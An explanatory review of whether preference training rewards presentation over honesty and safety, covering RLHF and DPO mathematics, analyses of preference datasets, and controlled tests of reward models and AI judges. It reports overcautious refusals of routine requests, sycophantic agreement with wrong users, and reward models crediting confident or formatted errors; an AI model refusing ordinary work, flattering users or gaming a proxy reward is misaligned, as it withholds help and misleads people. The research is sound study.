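# Does preference training reward style over honesty and safety in language models?

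## How preference training works and what is in dispute

Preference training is a stage in making a chatbot. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to continue text. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or another language model mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model until it gives more answers like the marked ones. The method is appealing because people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a rule for what makes an answer good.

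A rater's mark records which answer the rater liked, and raters like other things besides truth. A tidy list, bold type, extra length or a confident tone can all win a comparison. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of two of Google's small Gemma models and concluded that preference training relies far more on features of style than on features related to concepts like honesty. They may be right, but the finding may instead owe more to how they counted features than to what the training did.

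Style here means how an answer is presented (its length, lists, headings, bold type, punctuation and tone), as distinct from what it claims. Honesty means making claims the model has grounds for, with confidence that matches those grounds. Factual accuracy is closely related to honesty, but researchers measure it separately. Safety means not giving harmful help or content.

### From a comparison to a trained model

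InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, is the standard example of how developers collect preference pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields six to 36 pairs per ranking. The dataset contained about 33,000 prompts. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is respectable for a task like this. When labelling the training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Its written guidance for the evaluation counts clear language as helpful and rambling as unhelpful.

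An AI rater can do the same job. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a dataset in which GPT-4 grades four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on aspects such as how well they follow the instruction. Developers then form a preference pair from the top answer and a randomly picked lower-scoring one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, Lambert (2025) estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisier than AI data but less biased. This matters for style because noise averages out over a large dataset, while an AI rater's slight preference for lists affects every one of 100,000 pairs in the same direction.

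To learn from the pairs, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward for the whole answer, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-reward answer wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, it wins 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the higher-reward answer wins. A reward model is a network that developers adjust until its scores make the observed choices as likely as possible. It returns one number per answer, with no separate scores for accuracy and layout.

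In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from it, and β sets the price of drifting. Developers want the penalty because reward scores are only trustworthy for answers that resemble the ones the reward model learned from. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point: the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

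reference model's probability × exp(reward / β)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the model. Any model is optimal for some reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets developers train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the match between the two methods rests on an implicit assumption, so the claim that they have the same objective should be treated with caution. SimPO removes the reference model as well. It scores an answer by its average log probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one)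 and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a set margin. Because SimPO's objective has no reference model, the exponential formula does not apply to it directly.

### How a list comes to earn reward

An example with invented numbers shows how a surface trait gets into the reward. In each of 100 preference pairs, exactly one answer is accurate and exactly one is a list. The accurate answer is the list in 70 pairs and plain prose in the other 30, perhaps because the stronger models that supplied many of the accurate answers also write more lists. Raters check the facts half the time, and when they do, they pick the accurate answer. Otherwise they go by impression and pick the list 60% of the time.

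The list wins 56 of the 70 pairs (80%) and 9 of the 30 pairs where it is wrong (30%), so it wins 65 comparisons out of 100. The rate in real data is similar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked at 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one answer had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The part about impressions is a mild assumption. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and the same could easily hold for lists.

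The reward for using a list depends on which features the reward model can detect. Suppose it can score accuracy and layout separately, with one weight for accuracy and one for the list. The accurate list beats the inaccurate prose 80% of the time, so the two weights add up to ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. The accurate prose beats the inaccurate list 70% of the time, so the accuracy weight minus the list weight is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. The weights are therefore 1.12 for accuracy and 0.27 for the list.

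Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. This is plausible, since checking a claim is much harder than detecting a bullet point. The model then uses the list as a proxy for accuracy too, and the list's weight rises to ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. The list would earn reward even if no rater preferred lists. If the raters who skipped the facts had chosen at random, the answer with the list would still have won 60 out of 100 comparisons, only because accurate answers were more likely to contain lists. Real reward models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

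Even a weight of 0.27, small next to 1.12, can have a large effect because the formula for the optimum contains an exponential. If a list adds a weight w to the reward and everything else is equal, training multiplies the odds of a list by exp(w/β). The table shows the share of answers with lists at the optimum, given a reference model that writes a list in 20% of its answers.

| Weight on lists | How often a list beats equally good prose | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
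|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 22% | 29% | 75% |
| 0.27 | 57% | 30% | 79% | over 99% |
| 0.62 | 65% | 46% | 99% | over 99% |

The top row is the most worrying. A rater who picks the list 51 times out of 100 has a preference that nobody would notice in a labelling session. At β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, that preference raises the share of answers that use lists from a fifth to three quarters.

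The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real runs usually stop earlier. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce quite different chatbots because their rewards differ in scale.

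Accuracy can rise or fall. Under the reward model that responds to both traits, accurate answers gain even more than lists do, so a model that can write accurate lists will end up writing them. Under the reward model that responds only to layout, accuracy moves toward that of the model's own lists. Suppose two models are each right 62% of the time overall and are trained with the same raters and reward at β = 0.1. If the first model's lists are right 70% of the time and its prose 60%, its overall accuracy rises to about 70%. If the second model's lists are right 50% of the time and its prose 65%, its overall accuracy drops to about 50%.

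*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a general result: the change in any behaviour under KL-penalised training equals the covariance between that behaviour and the exponentiated reward, taken over the starting model's own answers. (Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear.) Predicting whether training will make a model less accurate therefore requires knowing whether the starting model's highest-scoring answers tend to be accurate. Average rewards are not enough to predict this, because a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the result. The direction of the change can also flip as the optimisation gets stronger.

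### Why some weight on style is legitimate

Raters can be right to prefer lists. Someone resetting a router in eight steps is better off with a numbered list than with a paragraph. Lambert defends this view against critics who dismiss RLHF as "just style transfer". He argues that style is closely tied to the information itself, and that people have always valued a good retelling.

He compares two answers from Tülu 3, an openly released family of models, to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version before preference training writes four paragraphs of prose. The version after it gives much the same information in a longer answer, with numbered points, bold headings and separate sections for applications and challenges. Many readers would find the second answer easier to use, though many others would find it bloated.

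There is some evidence that readers themselves prefer lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with human raters on length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The reward models disagreed with the human majority least on structure, in about 15% of cases, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness.

The dispute is therefore about how much style should count and what is lost by rewarding it. In the worked example, a list earns 0.27 when the reward model can also register accuracy, and that much may well be a fair reward for readability. The rise to 0.62 when the model can't register accuracy has nothing to do with readability. That increase is credit for accuracy given to answers that merely look accurate, and it is hard to defend.

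The two portions are hard to separate in practice. Lamparth and colleagues call a trait spurious if true quality does not depend on it when every other measured trait of the answer is held fixed, and clear layout will often not be spurious in that sense. They also stress that many different reward functions fit the same preference data equally well, however much data there is. The preference pairs alone therefore cannot show whether raters wanted the list or what usually came with it.

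### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that preference training rewards style over substance may mean that style earns reward, that style earns more reward than honesty or safety, or that training on such rewards makes models less honest or less safe.

The claim that style earns reward is the most modest of these claims and the easiest to test. Counting how often structured answers win is a start, but Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that simple correlations can lump several traits together, as the 65% in the worked example does. Better evidence comes from comparing the scores of two versions of one answer that have the same facts but different layouts. If the version with a list reliably scores higher, the layout is causing the difference.

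Comparing the reward for style with the reward for honesty or safety requires a common unit, and there is no obvious one. In the example, accuracy adds about four times as much reward as a list does. But an answer can also have bold type, headings, extra length and a confident tone. If each of these five features added 0.27 and the effects simply summed, together they would add 1.35, which is more than accuracy adds. The result therefore depends on how much style is compared with how large an error. The fairest test probably uses pairs that force a choice between style and accuracy or safety, such as a polished answer with a mistake and a plain correct one, or a well-presented harmful answer and a curt refusal.

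The instructions given to raters also matter. A reward model trained on InstructGPT's comparisons could rank a helpful falsehood above an unhelpful truth simply because OpenAI had asked its contractors to put helpfulness first. That would be a problem for honesty unrelated to formatting.

To show that preference training makes a model less honest or less safe, researchers must compare the same model before and after training. Scoring fixed answers cannot show this, because the trained model writes different answers from the ones in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues base their analysis on this difference. Ideally, the comparison would include another training run with the style component removed from the reward, since otherwise any loss of honesty could have some other cause.

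*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concedes that honesty is hard to measure in such models, because it means comparing what a model says with what it believes, and nobody can observe the beliefs directly. OpenAI instead measured truthfulness, by checking whether the model made up facts and how it answered a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Most later work has the same limitation, so "less honest" often means "less accurate on a particular set of questions". Refusal counts are also an unreliable measure of safety. Lambert recalls early chat models that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process (a routine way of stopping a program), and a simple count would score those refusals as safe.

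### Changes inside the model

A change in a model's internal features is a fourth thing again, separate from reward and from behaviour. The evidence for such changes usually rests on a sparse autoencoder. At each token, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and single numbers in it rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few entries that are left. In the notation of Ferrao and colleagues, it turns a state x into features f and back again:

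f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total size of f that keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry of f is a feature, which corresponds to one direction in the model's internal space, and another program usually generates a short label for it from text on which it is active. Researchers can also strengthen a feature by adding its direction back into the model, or remove it to see what changes. Ferrao and colleagues trained a small add-on that makes these adjustments automatically while it optimises for preferences.

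If training halves the activity of features with labels about honesty, something inside the model has changed, but the model has not necessarily become less honest. Such a feature might respond to text that discusses honesty, and a model can truthfully state the boiling point of water without discussing honesty. A model might also start overstating its confidence while the activity of every feature labelled "honesty" stays the same. Researchers can only determine whether the model has become less honest by checking its answers.

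## What raters reward: analyses of preference data

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so a reward for style should already be visible in the preference pairs. Researchers usually look for it by picking a few traits in advance, such as length or politeness, and checking how often answers with those traits win, which misses any trait they didn't think to check. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that first finds the traits on which paired answers differ, then tests which of them raters favour, and applies it to seven datasets.

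### From a pair of answers to a list of traits

Movva and colleagues first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's to get a numerical description of how the two differ, then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. The principle is the same as for a chatbot's internal states, but here the input comes only from finished answers. The autoencoder is also tiny, with 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of the trait and negative when the second does.

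To label a feature, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs of answers with very high values for that feature and ask what sets the first answers apart. They do this five times with different pairs to get five candidate labels. GPT-5 mini then marks which answer fits each label better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the label whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. About 20 of the 32 features remain in an average dataset. The mean correlation is only 0.33, so the labels are a rough guide to what the features respond to.

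The last step is a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(first answer chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

Many traits go along with length, so without the word-count term, the effect of extra words would be attributed to features such as detailed answers. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is the difference between how often an answer wins when it has more of the trait than its rival and how often it wins when it has less. A change of +20 points means winning roughly 60% of comparisons instead of 40%.

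They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness might dominate raters' choices there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This is sensible for a study of taste, but the results therefore can't show how raters choose between a well-formatted wrong answer and a plain correct one.

A handful of features account for much of what is predictable about the choices. Their average AUC, a measure of prediction where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that the researchers fine-tuned from a small Llama model. The features achieve about 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the study, found that just five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable signal.

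The 67% is a share of what a reward model can predict, and reward models are far from perfect at predicting choices. The share also varies widely between datasets. The features recover 93% of the reward model's improvement on votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers.

### Layout, length and concision

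The other datasets differ widely in who chose and what they chose between. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries each compare four answers. PRISM's annotators talked with 21 models about values and contested topics. The Reddit data uses upvotes on comments people wrote. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and the last is the preference mixture for the Tülu 3 models.

The table gives the main features for layout and detail. The numbers are changes in win rate, in percentage points, at equal word count.

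| Dataset | Layout | Brevity and detail |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type: +19. No lists or multiple options: +6 | Terse: +5. Brief, with no explanation: −1 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists: −48. Prose without an outline or template: −35 | No such feature |
| HH-RLHF | No such feature | Verbose and detailed: +2. Terse: −1 |
| PRISM | One general answer without lists or steps: +5 | Several informative sentences instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement: +44 |
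| Reddit | No feature mainly about layout | Concise, direct advice: +31. Long explanation or anecdote: +29. Detailed reply of several sentences: −10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Prose without numbered lists: −12. Prose instead of a numbered list: +1 | Essay-like instead of concise: +10. Brief, with no explanation: −28 |
| Tülu 3 | Structured, with lists or steps: +27. No Markdown formatting: −13 | Short and minimal: −34. Terse, with no elaboration: −9 |

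Single-digit effects warrant caution, since only seven of the 22 labelled features on LMArena were statistically significant predictors of votes. Some labels also overlap in confusing ways, such as the two for prose in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Movva and colleagues describe the preference for structured formatting as consistent across datasets. The table supports this for Community Alignment, LMArena and Tülu 3, and more weakly for PKU-SafeRLHF, but PRISM shows a slight preference against it. HH-RLHF has no layout feature, though its crowdworkers may well have liked lists. A regression can only detect a preference for a trait if the paired answers differ on it, and the chatbots of 2022 probably formatted their answers similarly. Movva and colleagues also distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its raters express.

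The table does not show whether raters reward length, because the regressions hold length fixed. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected quality scores from crowdworkers for 900 texts, most of them written by four language models. They found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

This helps explain why some researchers report that raters like long answers and others that they like concise ones. "Concise" can mean short or free of padding, and raters can want more material without wanting padding. Reddit users favour direct advice by 31 points when replies have the same number of words, so this isn't evidence that they want shorter replies. In the PKU-SafeRLHF and Tülu 3 data, minimal answers lose heavily even after adjusting for word count, presumably because they leave out things the reader needed.

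Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Reddit users also favour long explanations and anecdotes by 29 points, yet they mark down detailed replies of several sentences by 10 points. They may like stories but dislike being lectured, or the difference between the two features may not be clear from their labels.

A reward model might learn that people prefer longer answers without learning that this preference ends when the extra words stop being useful. The simpler pattern is much easier to learn, and a model that learned only that would keep rewarding length past the point where people lose patience.

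### Whether the list is the reason

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they found may not have caused raters' choices. On LMArena, the two answers usually come from different models, so some of the 19 points for Markdown may be due to better content, as with the accurate lists in the worked example.

Community Alignment is better evidence. The same model wrote all four answers to each prompt, so differences in model quality can't explain why prose loses to lists by 48 points. Some annotators also explained their choices. One picked an answer about a cycling trip because the list made the route easier to follow. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 such explanations with the features active for each pair. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, while 33% matched at least one randomly chosen inactive feature.

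Even there, the list format probably doesn't account for all 48 points. Community Alignment's answers came from a model prompted for diverse values, and some were reflections on culture or spirituality that offered little practical help. Those answers lose by 25 points. If they also tended to be in prose, part of the penalty on prose is a penalty on vagueness. The regressions can't separate the two, because each includes only one feature plus length.

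In the same dataset, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability lose by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples, someone who asked for outfit ideas for a formal event got a lecture about renting clothes, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to look for a host with renewable energy. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice rather than sustainability itself. A reward model that learned to mark down any mention of sustainability would also penalise it in answers where it is relevant.

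Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused the rater's choice. The correlations could therefore be harmful even if they aren't causal.

### Raters who disagree

The datasets differ more on tone than on layout. Reddit users and LMArena voters like jokes and informality, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers favour a neutral, non-profane tone by 14 points. PRISM's annotators dislike an informal tone more than any other trait that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Developers often mix datasets for training, so these preferences may partly cancel out.

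Results are also mixed for confidence, which is closer to honesty. In HH-RLHF, answers that express uncertainty or deflect the question lose by 14 points, and on LMArena, cautious, noncommittal answers lose by 21. PRISM's annotators penalise uncertainty in place of an answer by 10 points, but they also penalise definitive opinions on contested topics by 8. These features don't separate honest doubt from evasion, so a reward model might learn to avoid both. But for the same reason, the results don't prove that raters dislike a well-founded "I'm not sure".

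Individuals within one dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, annotators differ most over whether responses use paragraphs or lists, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs. A single reward model for everyone still rewards lists, despite this group's preference.

### Refusals and harmful requests

Refusing the user's request has the largest effect on LMArena. An answer that refuses loses 31 points, while headings, lists and bold type gain 19. In the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one answer typically refuses a toxic request and the other supplies the content, and voters overwhelmingly choose the answer that supplies it.

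The label "toxic" is debatable for some of these examples. In one, the user asked for a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers, and the losing model declined to write it. Other examples involve sexual material that most developers would want a model to refuse.

Answers that avoid sexual descriptions lose by 14 points. This didn't change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either answer contained an explicit refusal, so voters aren't only reacting to irritation at being refused.

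They then tested how these votes affect a reward model. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the anti-refusal feature was strongest. They trained one small Llama reward model on the altered data and another on the original votes, then tested both on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score.

On the safety questions, the reward model trained on the original votes chose the right answer 8.9% of the time. Guessing would have scored 25%, so training on those votes had made it prefer the wrong answers. After 1,000 swaps, its accuracy was 46.2%. The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 420%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error, which is the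 basis for the paper's claim that general performance did not suffer.

This is a strong result for such a small change to the data, but Movva and colleagues tested only a reward model. They did not train a chatbot on the corrected votes and check whether it became safer. The improved reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

The experiment also says little about style. The voters wanted something the safe answer withheld, and they would presumably have chosen it in plain paragraphs too. So LMArena votes can make a reward model less safe without any help from formatting. (Leaderboards that adjust their rankings for style would leave this problem in place.)

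The raters behind two other datasets do not seem to reward style more than safety, at least when features are compared one at a time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, answers that fulfil a harmful request lose by 34 points, a larger effect than that of any layout or brevity feature in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, answers that engage with violent or illegal requests lose by 14 points, while verbosity and terseness make little difference.

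Community Alignment and Reddit have no labelled feature about harmful requests, but this doesn't mean that their raters care more about lists than about safety. Raters can't reject a dangerous answer if neither option is dangerous.

The study by Hosking and colleagues has this limitation. They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error and a separate group to score overall quality from 1 to 5. They found that harmfulness had no weight in the overall scores, but the prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, and fewer than 1% of the answers were harmful.

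### Errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues found enough factual errors to study their effect on overall scores. The errors lowered the scores, but by much less than refusals of reasonable requests did. The scores alone don't establish that people care less about truth than about getting an answer, because an error counted only if the first group of crowdworkers noticed it.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured how many errors the crowdworkers missed. They instructed models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. They hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, who marked errors as before and had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves, leaving out refusals.

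| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but by the researchers' count they were the least accurate. The researchers' figures seem to rest on only about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that.

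Besides being modest, the cautious answers tended to be shorter, which gave them an advantage because they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

This is the best evidence in the preference data that raters can favor style over truth. Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores (0.68), though good answers might simply sound more assertive. Raters who value accuracy can still reward a confident falsehood if the confidence stops them from checking it. Paying them to care more about truth wouldn't fix this unless they also spent more time checking facts.

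### Agreement with the user

An answer can also please a rater by agreeing with the person asking. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 traits, including structure, concision, truthfulness, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user's beliefs. They put all the traits into one regression, so each trait's weight is estimated with the others held fixed.

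No trait had a large effect on its own; the strongest changed an answer's probability of winning by about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive traits, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to win, so the raters seem to have wanted both truth and agreement, which is a problem only when the user is wrong. One weakness is that GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, so any errors it missed were counted as truth.

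The regression, whose features included truthfulness, relevance and logical soundness, correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't used. A preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data did almost the same (about 72%). By contrast, the features Movva and colleagues derived from embeddings recovered only 30% of what a reward model could predict on HH-RLHF. The comparison is loose because the two studies filtered the data differently and used different measures, but it suggests that features derived from embeddings miss a good deal of substance, and that ranking them will make style look more important than it is.

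Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters prefer correction or agreement when the user is wrong. For each of 266 misconceptions, they showed crowdworkers without internet access two replies, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had used a preference model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, so these replies were unusually good and the task was harder than ordinary labelling.

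Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later re-tested the claim about agreement carefully in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. The answers came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and Community Alignment.

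In all three datasets, the two answers most often tied on agreeableness. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of HH-RLHF comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The effect has replicated, but it is modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that another 2026 paper, by Cheng and colleagues, found similarly small differences in four datasets.

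Much of the gap also comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The troubling cases are mostly in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships with other people. For the same kind of claims, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the answer that pushed back.

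High stakes also had opposite effects in the two datasets. The gap was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but 12.5 and 2.9 points, respectively, in HH-RLHF.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the raters' role explains some of this. Chatbot Arena voters picked whatever they personally liked, HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment annotators may have been thinking more about values. This explanation is plausible and fits how the same groups treat harmful requests, but the prompts and models also differ between the datasets. Finding out how much is due to the raters would require showing the same pairs to all three groups.

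## Controlled tests of reward models and AI judges

In controlled tests, researchers give a reward model two versions of an answer that differ only in style and compare the scores. This avoids the main weakness of preference data, where answers with lists also differ in other ways from the answers they are compared with.

Counting wins in such a test shows which style a model prefers, but not how strongly. A reward model that adds 0.01 to the score of every answer with a list will score the list higher in every pair that is otherwise identical, yet 0.01 would almost never lift a wrong answer above a correct one. To find out whether style outweighs accuracy, researchers need pairs in which the wrong answer has the preferred style and the correct answer does not.

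### Five traits, one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions per trait. For the first three, they took short questions from Chatbot Arena. Each sycophancy question expresses an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. The vagueness questions are about research on language processing, where a broad answer is clearly worse than a specific one.

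GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to have more of the trait, and then rewrote that version to have less. The researchers compared the two rewrites and set the original aside. Rewriting can change a text in unintended ways, such as smoothing the wording, and a comparison with the original would have credited those changes to the trait. They then calculated two rates:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the trait scores higher

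miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of three human raters choose differently

A reward model's high skew toward a trait isn't a fault if people want the trait too, but the model can still be faulty when its skew equals theirs. For example, if people and the model each pick the more agreeable answer half the time, but for opposite halves of the questions, their skews match and they disagree on every pair.

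The four reward models had from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on a public collection of preference pairs assembled by Skywork, an AI developer.

| Trait | Reward models favoured the version with more of it | People favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
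| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models' strongest preference is for structure, and people share it. Miscalibration for structure is low, with reward models and people disagreeing on 12.6% of pairs, but it would be fairly low even by chance. Two raters who independently picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs. Length and jargon are better examples of reward model error, because people mostly rejected the longer and more technical versions.

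The rewrites don't hold content perfectly fixed. In one example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and an effect on cortisol. Vagueness is barely a matter of style, since a vague answer leaves out information. The published example of a vague answer also consists of labelled categories, while the specific answer is in prose, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. The appendix also repeats the prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for removing structure should be, presumably because of a copying error.

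The human judgments have a weakness too. Paid raters judged four of the traits, but the researchers, who knew what the test was about, judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise.

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The judges favoured the more agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, far more often than people did. An AI judge may therefore be a worse source of training data than a person when the user is wrong.

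### Where the biases come from

The Skywork pairs contain some of the same preferences. Lists had a 65.5% win rate, and answers with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer had it. The small imbalance for jargon doesn't obviously explain why the reward models favoured it more than twice as often as people did in the controlled pairs.

Averaged over the five traits, having more of the trait correlates at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the traits as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, which understates the problem, because people mildly disliked the traits that the reward models favored.

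They also tried to correct the biases by adding 500 to 1,000 training pairs per trait. They took pairs in which neither answer had the trait and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to keep scoring the chosen answer higher. This weakens the link between having the trait and being chosen, but the rejected answer was already the worse one, so the reward model doesn't learn from these pairs how much the trait alone should affect the score.

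Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Nearly all the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness (down 22.7 points) and jargon (down 17.0). The 3.4-point drop for length could be chance (95% confidence interval −17.8 to +11.0). Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, but those changes could also be chance, and the reward models had not been more biased than people on either. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. So the training data can shift these biases, but pushing a reward model away from lists that readers like doesn't make it more accurate.

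### Style against correctness

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests how style affects a reward model's ability to pick the correct answer. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in a short version, a longer version in plain text, and a longer version with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three of them, the correct answer is more elaborate in another three, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the last three, which are the hard comparisons. Leading reward models of the time picked the correct answer in about 47% of the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing.

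A result near 50% means that style and correctness earned about the same extra reward. That could happen because the reward model gave style a lot of weight or because it barely detected the error. The second explanation is a serious possibility because RM-Bench's incorrect answers often contain only a subtle mistake. It also applies to the worked example in which the reward model could detect the list but not the facts.

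Reward models have changed a good deal since then. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three were second-generation Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older, much weaker model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The length test used grade-school maths problems, because an answer can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. Each reward model compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

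The old DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Reward models therefore do not all favour longer answers.

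The bias against doubt has lasted better. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer and left the answer itself unchanged. They argue that a good reward model should rank the four combinations like this:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ incorrect and hedged ≥ incorrect and direct

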